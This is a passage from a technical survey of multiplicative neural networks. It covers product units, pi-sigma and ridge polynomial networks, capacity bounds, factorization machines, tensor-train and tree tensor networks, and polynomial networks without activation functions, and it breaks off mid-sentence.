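A further experiment shows why restarts help. Leerink and colleagues gave the unit random weights, multiplied them all by a common factor $f$, and trained only $f$. As $f$ grows, the output for each input pattern oscillates at its own rate, and the loss combines these oscillations. Their plot of the loss for one function is smooth but has many valleys. Gradient descent quickly reaches the bottom of whichever valley it starts in, and then only a jump can take it to a deeper one. Training $f$ alongside the other weights, and setting the bias from the known output for the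 input whose entries are all 1, cut the average number of epochs from 44.3 to 32.9. They call these two additions hints.

For larger tasks, they started with a few product units and, if restarts didn't succeed within a set number of epochs, added another and redrew all the weights. Many other constructive methods freeze the existing weights when they add a unit, which would have limited the search to the new weights. They tested the network by assigning a random answer to each of the $2^N$ possible patterns of $N$ binary inputs. The upstart algorithm, an earlier constructive method, needs about $2^N/9$ units for this task, or 114 when $N = 10$. The product-unit network needed roughly half as many.

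They also added cosine units to *cascade-correlation*, a method that grows a network by training several candidate units at each step and keeping the best. In tests on random functions of seven to ten inputs, with five types of candidate available, all 1,460 units kept were cosine units. With ten inputs, training took an average of 2,591 epochs with cosine units alone and 4,411 with S-shaped ones.

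These results are strong evidence about expressivity on binary inputs. However, a random function has no pattern that would help a network predict new data, so the comparison measures only how compactly a network can memorize.

### Bounds on capacity

Durbin and Rumelhart estimated by experiment that a product unit with $N$ inputs can learn about $3N$ random binary patterns, compared with $2N$ for a summing unit. Higher capacity also has a drawback, because a network that can fit almost any answers needs more training examples before a good fit suggests that it will work on new data.

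The usual theoretical measure is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points for which a network can produce every possible set of yes-or-no labels by changing its weights. A summing unit with two inputs has a VC dimension of three. It can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but for any four points at least one labeling is impossible, such as exclusive-or on the corners of a square.

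There was some reason to worry about product units. Leerink and colleagues note that a single sine unit has infinite VC dimension, because a high enough frequency can fit any labels on suitably chosen points. A product unit with inputs of ±1 escapes this, if only because it has just $2^N$ possible inputs. With positive inputs the reason is different. The output exceeds a threshold $\theta > 0$ exactly when

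$$\sum_i w_i\log x_i > \log\theta,$$

so for yes-or-no answers the unit is a summing unit that reads logarithms.

Michael Schmitt, a mathematician at the Ruhr University Bochum, extended the analysis to whole networks in *On the Complexity of Computing and Learning with Multiplicative Neural Networks* (2002), first issued as a report with the same title (2000). He considers networks that mix product units with sigmoidal units, which are additive neurons with an S-shaped activation function. The upper bound on their capacity is a polynomial of the same order of magnitude as the best bound then known for purely sigmoidal networks, and it holds even when training may choose the type of each unit. Judging by this bound, replacing sums with products does not greatly increase the number of examples needed, though upper bounds can be loose and the true capacities may differ more.

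Stacking product units raises capacity. In *Product Unit Neural Networks with Constant Depth and Superlinear VC Dimension*, Schmitt shows that the capacity of a single product unit grows only linearly, and constructs networks with two hidden layers whose VC dimension grows faster than linearly.

In *On the Capabilities of Higher-Order Neurons*, Schmitt also proves that units with $k$ freely chosen product terms in $n$ variables have a VC dimension of at least $nk+1$, which is 51 for ten inputs and five terms. If a designer fixes the five terms in advance, as Giles and Maxwell did, the unit is linear in those terms and its VC dimension is at most six.

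### Multiplying learned sums

Learned exponents are the source of the complex numbers, and for inputs of ±1 they also produce the many valleys in the loss. The pi-sigma network, which Yoan Shin and Joydeep Ghosh introduced in 1991, has no learned exponents. In the form given by Epitropakis and Vrahatis (2005), in *Root finding and approximation approaches through neural networks*, it computes

$$y = \sigma\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\big(w_{k0} + w_{k1}x_1 + \dots + w_{kN}x_N\big)\Big),$$

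where $\sigma$ is an activation function. Training adjusts the weights inside the $K$ sums, while the connections from the sums to the product are fixed. Negative inputs need no special treatment, and the expression inside $\sigma$ is a polynomial of degree at most $K$.

Each sum has $N+1$ weights, including its bias, so a network with $K$ sums has $K(N+1)$ weights. With 100 inputs and degree three, the network has 303 weights, while a unit with a separate weight for every product up to that degree has 176,851. Raising the network's degree by one adds 101 weights.

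The weights can also have a direct meaning. Epitropakis and Vrahatis describe a network with one input that multiplies together the factors $x-\rho_1$, $x-\rho_2$ and so on, and another polynomial for whatever remains. When the network matches a given polynomial, the learned numbers $\rho_k$ are roots of that polynomial. For $x^2-5x+6=(x-2)(x-3)$, they would be 2 and 3.

Pi-sigma networks also did well on parity. Malinovská and colleagues report that Ghosh and Shin's networks had a success rate an order of magnitude better than that of ordinary multilayer networks. With inputs of ±1, a pi-sigma network can compute parity exactly by setting each of $N$ sums equal to a different input and multiplying them. But this takes $N(N+1)$ weights, or 110 for ten inputs, while a product unit needs ten. The designer also has to choose a large enough number of sums, $K$.

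Pi-sigma networks save weights but are less expressive. A product is zero wherever one of its factors is zero, and every sum that depends on the input is zero somewhere, so one product can't equal $x_1^2+x_2^2+1$, which is never zero. A single pi-sigma product is one term of a CP decomposition, as described in the first section, and most coefficient tensors need many terms.

### Ridge polynomial networks

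The obvious remedy is to add up several products. Shin and Ghosh (1995), in *Ridge polynomial networks*, do this with products of increasing length:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} P_j(x), \qquad P_j(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{j}\big(w_{ji}\cdot x + b_{ji}\big).$$

Here $w_{ji}\cdot x$ is a weighted sum of the inputs and $b_{ji}$ is a bias. A factor is constant when all its weights are zero. The network computes $x_1^2+x_2^2+1$ when $P_1 = 1$, $P_2 = x_1 \cdot x_1$, and $P_3 = x_2 \cdot x_2 \cdot 1$. At (2, 3), its output is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14.

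The same construction works for every polynomial. Any polynomial is a sum of multiples of powers of weighted sums, as in the first section's identities for $x_1x_2$ and $3x_1^2x_2$. Each power is a product of identical factors. One factor can absorb the multiple in front, and constant factors of 1 bring the product to the required length. (A function of a single weighted sum is a *ridge function*, since its graph is level in every direction that leaves the sum unchanged, which gives the network its name.)

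A sufficiently large ridge polynomial network can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. This universality follows from Weierstrass's theorem, which establishes the same result for polynomials.

In a ridge polynomial network, a product of three sums of 100 inputs has 303 weights but only 301 degrees of freedom, because doubling one factor and halving another leaves the product unchanged. The network needs at least 588 products, each with at most three non-constant factors, to cover all 176,851 coefficients of a general cubic. Ridge polynomial networks therefore save weights only when the target is a sum of few products.

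Since nobody usually knows that number in advance, training begins with $P_1$ and adds longer products one at a time until the error is low enough. Epitropakis and Vrahatis recommend training the network with global search methods that evolve a population of candidate weights, instead of gradient descent, but they report no experiments with either.

### Later trainable product layers

Researchers who returned to product units in the 2010s mostly kept gradient descent and changed the unit. In *Leveraging Product as an Activation Function in Deep Networks*, Godfrey and Gashler (2018) removed the exponents and multiplied only a small window of neighbouring outputs from an additive layer, making each unit a small pi-sigma product. They tested windows of two to eight outputs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Accuracy was better with smaller windows and fell sharply above four. With a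 window of two, the layer is the elementwise product $Ux \odot Vx$ from the first section.

Godfrey and Gashler also trained a network with three such layers on random polynomials in two variables. It had about half as many weights as a comparable network with leaky ReLU (a ReLU variant that passes on a fraction of each negative total), and its error was lower at every degree from one to ten. Its error rose noticeably at degrees nine and ten, which it could not represent exactly because three layers that each multiply pairs reach at most degree $2^3 = 8$.

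Malinovská and colleagues wanted the product layer to learn which factors to use. In *QuasiNet* each factor is

$$1 - \sigma(w)(1-h),$$

where $h$ is the output of a hidden unit, between −1 and 1, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any weight $w$ into a number between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(w)$ is near 0 the factor is about 1 and the hidden unit has no effect, and when it is near 1 the factor is about $h$. The factor therefore matches exponents of zero and one at the extremes and moves in a straight line between them, without complex numbers. On parity with seven inputs, all 100 of their networks found a solution with 15 hidden units. An ordinary network did so in 33 of 100 runs, even with 45 hidden units and up to 10,000 epochs. Parity again favours a multiplicative design, and Malinovská and colleagues themselves call for comparisons on other tasks.

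Other work has kept the learned exponents and made the inputs positive. In *Function and pattern extrapolation with product-unit networks* (2019), Dellen, Jaekel and Wolnitza took the inputs' absolute values and revisited the eight-input parity problem, which backpropagation had solved in only two of ten runs in 1995. Their network had many product units instead of one, and gradient descent reached perfect accuracy. They suspect that a larger network has more correct solutions, which makes one easier to find.

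Dellen and colleagues were mainly interested in extrapolation. They trained a network with two product units on $x_1\sqrt{x_2} + x_1^{1.8}$, using inputs from 0 to 2, and tested it on inputs up to 4. Beyond the training range, its predictions stayed close to the true values, while an additive network with ten hidden units mostly failed. However, the target is exactly a sum of two product units, and they found that extrapolation was best when the number of units matched the number of terms. The product-unit network also needed a learning rate (the size of each training step) one-tenth of the additive network's.

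*PURe* (Li, Jaekel and Dellen, 2025) has since used product units in deep residual networks for images. Each block in a residual network adds its result to its own input, so a signal can pass even when the block contributes little. In each block, one convolution, a weighted sum over neighbouring pixels, is replaced with a product of the same pixels raised to learned powers. A learned minimum keeps the values positive. On photographs of galaxies, the 34-layer network averaged 84.3 percent accuracy over five runs, against 82.8 percent for the standard version with the same number of weights. On ImageNet, a much larger set of everyday photographs, the 34-layer product-unit network reached 80.3 percent, against 78.2 percent for the standard one. The standard network's ImageNet figure was taken from its original publication, so some of the gap may come from differences in training.

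The most careful comparison uses tabular data. In *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026) trained each of five types of network 25 times on each of six datasets. They limited the size of each gradient step for the networks with product units. The complex-valued product-unit network had the lowest average error on four datasets but the highest of the five types when predicting concrete strength. A plain additive network was best at predicting yacht resistance, and the real-valued product-unit network was not the best on any dataset.

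The largest gain was on an artificial dataset with the formula

$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5,$$

where the complex version had 54 percent less error than the plain additive network. Li and colleagues then changed pairs of inputs together and separately to measure how strongly each pair interacts in the trained networks. The true pair, $x_1$ and $x_2$, received 61 percent of the total interaction strength in the complex version and 31 percent in the additive network. Some of this advantage may come from the sine in the formula and not from the product inside it. A complex product unit computes sines and cosines of weighted combinations of its inputs' logarithms and phases, much as the unit of 1989 became a cosine, and the real-valued version reduced the error by only 6 percent.

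## Tensor factorizations and tensor networks

Pi-sigma networks use fewer weights but cannot represent most polynomials. Researchers in recommender systems and quantum physics found a more flexible compromise, in which the model has a coefficient for every product but computes each one from a much smaller set of shared numbers.

### Factorization machines

A recommender system predicts which films a user will like. A common encoding gives each user and each film its own input, which is 1 when that user or film is involved and 0 otherwise. The weight on the product of a user's input and a film's input describes how well the user and film match. MovieLens 100K, a standard set of 100,000 film ratings, has 943 users and 1,682 films, so there are about 1.59 million such weights. About 94 percent of them belong to pairs without a rating, so the training data provide no evidence about them.

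Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, replaced each pair's weight with the dot product of two short learned vectors, one for each input:

$$\hat y = w_0 + \sum_j w_jx_j + \sum_{j<k} (v_j \cdot v_k)\,x_jx_k.$$

If a user's vector is (1, 2) and a film's is (3, −1), the weight on the pair is 3 − 2 = 1. Training on each rating changes the vectors of one user and one film, which also changes the weights on all other pairs that include either, so the model has a reasonable weight even for a pair that never occurs in the data. With vectors of length 10, the 2,625 users and films require 26,250 numbers.

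The sum over pairs looks expensive, but it simplifies. If $v_{jf}$ is entry $f$ of the vector $v_j$, then

$$\sum_{j<k} v_{jf}v_{kf}\,x_jx_k = \tfrac12\Big[\Big(\sum_j v_{jf}x_j\Big)^2 - \sum_j v_{jf}^2x_j^2\Big],$$

so the cost grows with the number of inputs and not with the number of pairs.

In the notation of the first section, the dot products form a symmetric matrix $VV^\top$, and the model uses only its off-diagonal entries. If the vectors have enough dimensions, they can produce any set of pair weights, because adding a large enough constant to the diagonal turns any symmetric matrix into one of this form. Using fewer dimensions limits the rank of the matrix, so the pair weights must share structure.

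For products of three or more inputs, factorization machines use a CP decomposition, so some targets again have no best approximation.

### The tensor train

Novikov, Trofimov and Oseledets (2016), in *Exponential Machines*, went further and gave a coefficient to every subset of the inputs. With three inputs, the model is

$$\hat y = W_{000} + W_{100}x_1 + W_{010}x_2 + W_{001}x_3 + W_{110}x_1x_2 + W_{101}x_1x_3 + W_{011}x_2x_3 + W_{111}x_1x_2x_3.$$

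Unlike in the first section, each index of $W$ here belongs to one input, and its value is 1 if that input is in the product and 0 if it is not. Each input therefore has two *local features*, the constant 1 and $x_j$ itself, and each term uses one of them from every input, so no input is ever squared. With 100 inputs, the tensor has $2^{100}$ entries, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

A *tensor train* computes each entry as a product of small matrices:

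$$W_{i_1i_2\dots i_d} = G_1[i_1]\,G_2[i_2]\cdots G_d[i_d].$$

$G_1[i_1]$ is a row vector of length $r$, $G_d[i_d]$ is a column vector of the same length, and each factor between them is an $r \times r$ matrix. We call $r$ the *internal dimension* of the train. Physicists use the same format for quantum states of many particles and call it a *matrix product state*, with $r$ as the bond dimension. With 100 inputs and $r = 10$, each of the 98 inner inputs has two 10 × 10 matrices and each of the two end inputs has two vectors of length 10, which makes 19,640 numbers in total.

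The computer never has to build the full tensor. Each matrix depends on only one index, so the sum over all $2^d$ subsets separates into a product with one factor per input:

$$\hat y = \prod_{k=1}^{d}\big(G_k[0] + x_kG_k[1]\big).$$

The calculation starts with the row vector at the left end and multiplies it by one matrix after another. This takes on the order of $r^2d$ operations, a few tens of thousands in this example.

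The clump-counting task of Giles and Maxwell shows what the train carries along. A train of internal dimension 3 computes the count, $\sum_j x_j - \sum_j x_jx_{j+1}$, with the same matrix for every pixel:

$$G[0] + xG[1] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x & x \\ 0 & 0 & -x \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the row vector holds the constant 1, the previous pixel and the number of clumps so far. These three numbers are enough for a string of any length. Multiplying the vector by this matrix replaces the previous pixel with $x$, and adds $x$ minus the product of $x$ and the previous pixel to the count. For the string 1101, the vector starts as (1, 0, 0) and becomes (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and finally (1, 1, 2), so there are two clumps.

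Other functions need a much larger internal dimension, and the order of the inputs can decide which. Cut a train in two and arrange its coefficients in a matrix, with a row for each product of inputs on the left and a column for each product of inputs on the right. Every entry of this matrix is the dot product of two vectors of length $r$, so $r$ must be at least the matrix's rank. Now consider

$$(1+x_1x_2)(1+x_3x_4)\cdots(1+x_{63}x_{64}).$$

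An internal dimension of 2 suffices in this order, because the train never has to carry the value of more than one unmatched input. If all the odd-numbered inputs come first, the matrix at the middle cut is an identity matrix with $2^{32}$ rows, so the train needs an internal dimension of about 4.3 billion.

### Training an exponential machine

Novikov and colleagues compared two ways of training. The simpler is ordinary gradient descent on the entries of the small matrices. The other, Riemannian optimization, follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the full tensor. Such a step would normally increase the internal dimension, so they project the gradient onto the directions in which the train can move without changing its internal dimension, take a step, and round the result back to dimension $r$.

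Rounding relies on the *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of outer products in order of size, so a program can drop the smallest. A best tensor-train approximation with a given internal dimension always exists, which is not true of CP. A series of SVDs finds a good approximation, though not necessarily the best, as Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models*.

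On an HIV dataset with 160 features, which give the model $2^{160}$ coefficients, the Riemannian method reached a very low training loss about 20 times faster than gradient descent. However, the model overfitted, which is not surprising with only 1,300 training examples.

The starting point mattered at least as much. When Novikov and colleagues filled the matrices with random numbers, training on the HIV data made no progress. They suggest two reasons. A product of 160 random factors tends to be either tiny or enormous, and a random train may give too much weight to products of many inputs. They instead trained an ordinary linear model first and converted it into a train, which requires an internal dimension of only 2. Starting from a random linear model worked about as well, so randomness itself wasn't the problem. A mostly additive start also worked better in the 2016 experiment described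 in the first section.

The test best suited to exponential machines used 30 inputs of ±1 and a target made of 20 random products of six inputs each. The score is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary networks with up to four layers scored 0.50. An exponential machine with internal dimension 3 reached 0.79 in about a minute. With dimension 16 it reached 0.96 in 13.6 hours, and a degree-six factorization machine reached the same score in 10.8 hours.

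On MovieLens, which had no planted products, modelling every interaction of every degree added almost nothing. The exponential machine scored 0.784, compared with 0.782 for logistic regression, which uses no products.

### Stoudenmire and Schwab's digit classifier

Stoudenmire and Schwab (2016), in *Supervised Learning With Quantum-Inspired Tensor Networks*, came to the same format from physics and applied it to images. Their local features turn each grey value $x$ between 0 and 1 into the vector

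$$\big(\cos\tfrac{\pi}{2}x,\ \sin\tfrac{\pi}{2}x\big),$$

which is (1, 0) for a white pixel and (0, 1) for a black one. They shrank the MNIST digits to 14 × 14 pixels to save training time and strung the 196 pixels together in a zigzag. An output for one digit is a weighted sum of $2^{196}$ products, each with 196 factors. (It is a polynomial in the local features, though not in the grey values.)

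If the image is purely black and white, all but one of these products are zero, and the output is a single entry of the coefficient tensor. An unrestricted tensor would therefore be a lookup table with one entry for every possible image, and could not generalize to new ones. Any ability to do so has to come from the restriction to a small internal dimension.

Training sweeps back and forth along the train, working on two neighbouring tensors at a time:

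1. Multiply the two tensors together into one larger tensor.
2. Change that tensor by a gradient step, with the rest of the train fixed.
3. Split it again with an SVD, and drop the smallest terms.
4. Move one position along and repeat.

The third step lets the program choose the internal dimension separately at each junction, based on how many large terms it finds. The method comes from the density matrix renormalization group, an algorithm physicists have used since 1992.

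Two or three sweeps were usually enough. With an internal dimension of at most 10, the test error was about 5 percent, and at 20 it was 2 percent. At 120, the largest dimension Stoudenmire and Schwab tried, it was 0.97 percent, or 97 of the 10,000 test images. Such a train can have up to 5.8 million weights, and they were surprised that it generalized so well without any penalty on the size of the weights.

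The main drawback is that every update uses all the training images. Most networks train on small random batches, which takes far less computation, but Stoudenmire and Schwab could not get the same accuracy when they combined batches with sweeping.

### From chains to trees

A tensor train is one kind of *tensor network*, the general name for a set of small tensors connected to represent a larger one. An older kind, the *Tucker decomposition*, consists of a smaller core tensor and one matrix per index that maps between the core and the full tensor. For a 100 × 100 × 100 tensor, which has a million entries, a 10 × 10 × 10 core and three 100 × 10 matrices have 4,000 entries in total. This works well for three indices but not for a hundred, because the core has as many indices as the full tensor, and even a core of size 2 in every direction would have $2^{100}$ entries.

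The *hierarchical Tucker decomposition* avoids the large core by arranging the indices in a tree. It combines them in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, with a small set of weights at each junction.

Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015) showed in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* that such a tree is equivalent to a deep network called a *convolutional arithmetic circuit*. Like the convolutional networks used for images, these circuits alternate weighted sums with *pooling*, which merges neighbouring values into one. They pool by multiplying the values instead of taking the maximum or average, as standard networks do, and have no activation functions after the first layer.

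The input is a set of $N$ image patches $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The first layer applies $M$ functions $f_1, \dots, f_M$, such as ordinary neurons, to every patch. Each output is then a weighted sum of all products that take one function value from each patch:

$$h(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \sum_{d_1,\dots,d_N=1}^{M} A_{d_1\dots d_N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} f_{d_i}(x_i).$$

The coefficient tensor $A$ has $M^N$ entries. A shallow network, with one hidden layer, represents it by a CP decomposition. Each of its $Z$ channels forms one weighted sum per patch and multiplies all $N$ of them together:

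$$h = \sum_{z=1}^{Z} a_z\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{d=1}^{M} a^{z,i}_d f_d(x_i)\Big).$$

A deep network multiplies only two neighbouring positions at a time, mixes the channels with new weighted sums, and repeats this until a single position is left. This takes $\log_2 N$ layers and gives a hierarchical Tucker decomposition. With enough channels, both networks can represent every coefficient tensor, so the question is how many channels each needs.

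### The depth-efficiency theorem

Let $r$ be the smaller of $M$ and the number of channels in the deep network's first hidden layer. Cohen and colleagues proved that for almost all weights of the deep network, a shallow network needs at least

$$r^{N/2}$$

channels to compute the same function. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights, so weights drawn from any continuous distribution avoid them with probability one. With 64 patches, ten functions per patch and ten channels in every layer, a deep network with one output has 12,610 weights after the first layer. The shallow network would need $10^{32}$ channels.

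The proof compares the ranks of matrices. It flattens the coefficient tensor into a matrix whose rows correspond to the odd-numbered patches and whose columns correspond to the even-numbered ones. Each channel of the shallow network contributes one outer product, which flattens into a matrix of rank one, so with $Z$ channels the rank is at most $Z$.

In the deep network, the first hidden layer combines patch 1 with patch 2, patch 3 with patch 4, and so on. One patch in each pair indexes the rows of a matrix and the other indexes the columns, and this matrix normally has rank $r$. When the next layer multiplies two pairs, their matrices form a Kronecker product, which contains every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other. Its rank is the product of the two ranks, so four patches give rank $r^2$. The rank squares again at each later layer, reaching $r^{N/2}$ once all $N/2$ pairs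 are combined.

The weighted sums between the layers can reduce this rank only if certain determinants are zero. These determinants are polynomials in the network's weights, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume, which is the reason for the "almost all".

For example, a deep network computes the product of 32 factors $(1+x_1x_2)(1+x_3x_4)\cdots$ from above with two channels per layer. The product's flattened matrix is the identity with $2^{32}$ rows, so a shallow network needs at least 4.3 billion channels, one for every term in the expanded product.

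The bound still holds when the deep network uses the same weights at every position, as convolutional networks do. A shallow network that shares weights this way can represent only symmetric coefficient tensors, so shuffling the patches doesn't change its output. The bound also applies to approximation, since a shallow network with too few channels can't approximate the deep network's function arbitrarily closely.

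How closely a small shallow network can approximate the function depends on the singular values of the flattened matrix. If a few of them dominate, the network may be accurate enough for practical purposes. The theorem also describes typical weights, but training searches for unusual ones, and the functions useful for recognizing images may well be close to the theorem's exceptions.

### What changes with rectifiers

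In *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions*, Cohen and Shashua (2016) applied the same method to networks with ReLU and standard pooling. They replaced the product $a \cdot b$ in the decompositions with the operation that these networks perform on two values, which for max pooling is

$$g(a,b) = \max(a, b, 0).$$

Average pooling severely restricts what these networks can represent. With it, the shallow network adds up separate contributions from each patch, so it cannot represent any interaction between patches, however many channels it has. The deep network can represent more functions, but not all of them.

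With max pooling, both networks can represent any function, and depth can still reduce the number of channels exponentially. For the 64 patches above, some weights give the deep network a function that the shallow network needs at least $3 \times 10^{29}$ channels to compute. This gap no longer holds for almost all weights, because random weights have a positive probability of giving the deep network a function that a shallow network can compute with a single channel.

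This is because a maximum can depend on only one of its arguments. If the weights make the first value in every pair always larger than the second, the output depends on one patch alone, and small changes to the weights don't alter this. A product depends on both factors unless one of them is exactly constant, and almost any change to the weights would make that factor vary.

Cohen and Shashua also argued, with a small simulation but no proof, that these cases become rare as the number of channels grows. The practical difference may therefore be slight in wide networks. They still concluded that multiplicative circuits benefit more from depth, and conjectured that better training methods could make these circuits provably superior to rectifier networks. No such network has replaced the standard ones in the ten years since.

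### Tensor networks in 2025 and 2026

Valverde and colleagues reviewed the field in April 2026 and found tensor networks largely absent from state-of-the-art AI. Most of the evidence still comes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of small clothing images.

Accuracy on those datasets has improved. On Fashion-MNIST, *Machine learning with tree tensor networks, CP rank constraints, and tensor dropout* (2023) reports 88.0 percent accuracy for an earlier matrix product state and 90.3 percent for its own tree, which stores the tensor at each node as a low-rank CP decomposition. Žunkovič (2022), in *Deep tensor networks with matrix product operators*, reached 91.7 percent on Fashion-MNIST and an error of 0.49 percent on MNIST, about half that of Stoudenmire and Schwab.

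Colour photographs have been much harder. Blagoveschensky and Phan (2020), in *Deep convolutional tensor network*, built a network that did well on both simpler datasets but badly on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The network overfitted, adding layers made the overfitting worse, and they could not explain why.

Nie (2025), in *Deep Tree Tensor Networks*, reports results comparable to those of leading architectures on several benchmarks, including ImageNet. *When AI meets quantum information* (2026) counts Nie's network among the models that have substantially narrowed the gap. The network uses learned features for image patches and shares weights across the image. Because it stacks elementwise products, it is also a deep polynomial network. It unfolds into a tree tensor network only without layer normalization, an optional step that improves performance but rescales signals by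 an input-dependent amount.

The feature map is one of several difficulties that have held back the more traditional designs. With the cosine and sine features, the output as a function of any single pixel always has the form $a\cos\frac{\pi}{2}x + b\sin\frac{\pi}{2}x$, whatever the internal dimension. Nie regards the lack of products of an input with itself as a main reason for poor results on complex images. Using more features per pixel would help but risks overfitting. On a toy problem with 200 overlapping points, Stoudenmire and Schwab got a nearly optimal boundary with two features per input and a highly irregular one with six.

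Images also fit badly into a chain. If a train processes a 14 × 14 image row by row, a cut between two rows separates 14 pairs of vertical neighbours. If each pair contributed a factor like $1+x_1x_2$, the train would need an internal dimension of $2^{14}$ = 16,384 at that cut, or about 268 million for the original 28 × 28 image. A grid of tensors matches the image better, but evaluating one exactly takes a great deal of computation. Trees take little computation to evaluate, but they keep some neighbouring pixels far apart. In one binary tree, information from the left and right halves of the image is combined only after seven transitions between layers. Using four branches per junction reduces this to three, and accuracy improved with more branches in the 2023 experiments.

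Long products also cause numerical problems. If each of 784 pixels contributes a factor of 0.7, the product is about $10^{-121}$, which standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. Cohen and colleagues suggest working with logarithms, which turn products into sums.

Tensor networks have become easier to optimize since 2016 because ordinary gradient descent can now train many of them. *Quantum-Inspired Machine Learning* (2023) describes this alternative to sweeping. Users still have to choose the internal dimensions. Graphics processors are also poorly suited to tensor networks, because they are fastest at large, regular matrix multiplications but a tensor network needs many small ones. Valverde and colleagues warn that reducing the number of operations therefore often saves no time.

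Reviewers disagree about whether the problem is fundamental. Valverde and colleagues see no fundamental theoretical limitation, and blame a field led by physicists and mathematicians who cared more about elegance than about software and realistic tests. *When AI meets quantum information* suggests that the lack of activation functions may fundamentally limit these models on some tasks. The universality results make a strict limit on expressivity unlikely. But the models failed to generalize on CIFAR10, and better software alone would probably not have fixed that.

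Tensor formats have been more successful at compressing ordinary networks. Valverde and colleagues cite a tensor-train version of a word-embedding layer that had 441 times fewer parameters and classified film reviews 1 percent more accurately. Such a layer multiplies weights together to reconstruct a large weight matrix. It doesn't multiply signals, so it adds no multiplicative interactions to the network.

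The clearest advantage of tensor networks is in tractability. SHAP values, a popular measure of how much each input contributed to a prediction, require an average over all subsets of the inputs and are NP-hard to compute for general neural networks. Valverde and colleagues cite a 2025 result that they can be computed exactly and efficiently for tensor trains. The individual matrices are harder to interpret. Inserting any invertible matrix $B$ and its inverse between two neighbours,

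$$G_1G_2 = (G_1B)(B^{-1}G_2),$$

changes both of them and leaves the function as it was. An analyst must first bring the train into a standard form, for example by a sequence of SVDs, before its parts can mean anything.

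## Deep polynomial networks without activation functions

In the tree networks of the previous section, each product takes one value from every image patch, so the network never multiplies a patch by itself. The networks in this section alternate weighted sums with elementwise products and can use the same input many times, which gives polynomials of very high degree with a manageable number of weights.

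### From coefficient tensors to a recursion

*Π-nets* (Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues, 2020) starts from a general polynomial of degree $N$, which has a separate coefficient tensor for each degree. If every tensor gets its own CP decomposition, the first degree needs one weight matrix, the second needs two, and so on. A polynomial of degree ten then needs 55 matrices, not counting the output matrix. Π-nets reuse matrices across degrees, so they need only ten.

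Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, a longer account of the same work, write out the sharing for degree three. Let $z$ be the input, let $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$ be weight matrices with one row per channel, and let $C$ be the output matrix. With $o$ for the output and $r$ for the channel, the coefficients are

$$W^{(1)}_{oi} = \sum_r C_{or}(U_1)_{ri},$$

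$$W^{(2)}_{oij} = \sum_r C_{or}(U_1)_{ri}\big[(U_2)_{rj} + (U_3)_{rj}\big],$$

$$W^{(3)}_{oijk} = \sum_r C_{or}(U_1)_{ri}(U_2)_{rj}(U_3)_{rk}.$$

Each outer product of weight vectors becomes an elementwise product of weighted sums, as in the first section. Apart from a constant $\beta$, the output is therefore $C$ times

$$U_1z + (U_2z)\odot(U_1z) + (U_3z)\odot(U_1z) + (U_3z)\odot(U_2z)\odot(U_1z).$$

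This factorizes into $(\mathbf{1}+U_3z)\odot(\mathbf{1}+U_2z)\odot U_1z$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Multiplying the factors from right to left gives the Π-net recursion:

$$x_1 = U_1z, \qquad x_n = (U_nz)\odot x_{n-1} + x_{n-1},$$

with the output $Cx_N + \beta$.

For example, take two inputs and a single channel with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then $x_1 = z_1$, and the two steps are

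$$x_2 = z_2z_1 + z_1,$$

$$x_3 = (z_1+z_2)(z_1z_2+z_1) + z_1z_2 + z_1 = z_1 + z_1^2 + 2z_1z_2 + z_1^2z_2 + z_1z_2^2.$$

At (2, 3), the recursion gives 2, then 8, then 48. The five terms of the expanded polynomial are 2, 4, 12, 12 and 18, which also sum to 48.

Each channel is a pi-sigma product in which one factor has no bias and the others have biases fixed at 1. A single Π-net polynomial is therefore closely related to the ridge polynomial network of 1995. *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant improves polynomial nets* (2022) uses a simpler form, $C(U_Nz\odot\cdots\odot U_1z)$. If the input includes a constant 1, every factor has a trainable bias.

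### Mixing the channels

In the recursion above, the channels have no influence on each other until the output matrix adds them up. A second variant mixes them at every step:

$$x_n = (A_nz)\odot(S_nx_{n-1} + b_n).$$

The right-hand factor is an ordinary layer without an activation function, so multiplying each layer's result by weighted sums of the original input turns a stack of such layers into a polynomial network. Each step requires an additional square matrix $S_n$. A third variant also adds $x_{n-1}$ to the result, as a residual network does.

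Chrysos and colleagues compared the three variants by training them to generate images of clothing and faces. The networks had no activation functions except one that kept the final pixel values in range, and all three produced images of similar quality. In their main experiments, the researchers used the second variant for image generation and the third for image classification.

The second variant also describes part of StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces. At each layer, StyleGAN multiplies the current features by weighted sums of a transformed random vector. Chrysos and colleagues suggest that these products explain its improvement over its predecessor, though StyleGAN also uses activation functions.

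### Adding a degree or doubling it

Each step of the recursion multiplies by the original input, which raises the degree by one, so a polynomial of degree 32 needs 32 input matrices.

The degree grows much faster if each polynomial receives the output of the previous one instead. A *quadratic block* computes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + W(Ux_l \odot Vx_l),$$

which doubles the degree, as a layer of Ivakhnenko's networks could. Five blocks reach degree 32. In general, stacking $L$ polynomials of degree $B$ gives degree $B^L$.

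The number of weights grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, so the coefficients depend heavily on each other. In the simplest case, with one channel and all weights equal to 1, each block replaces $x$ with $x + x^2$. Two blocks give

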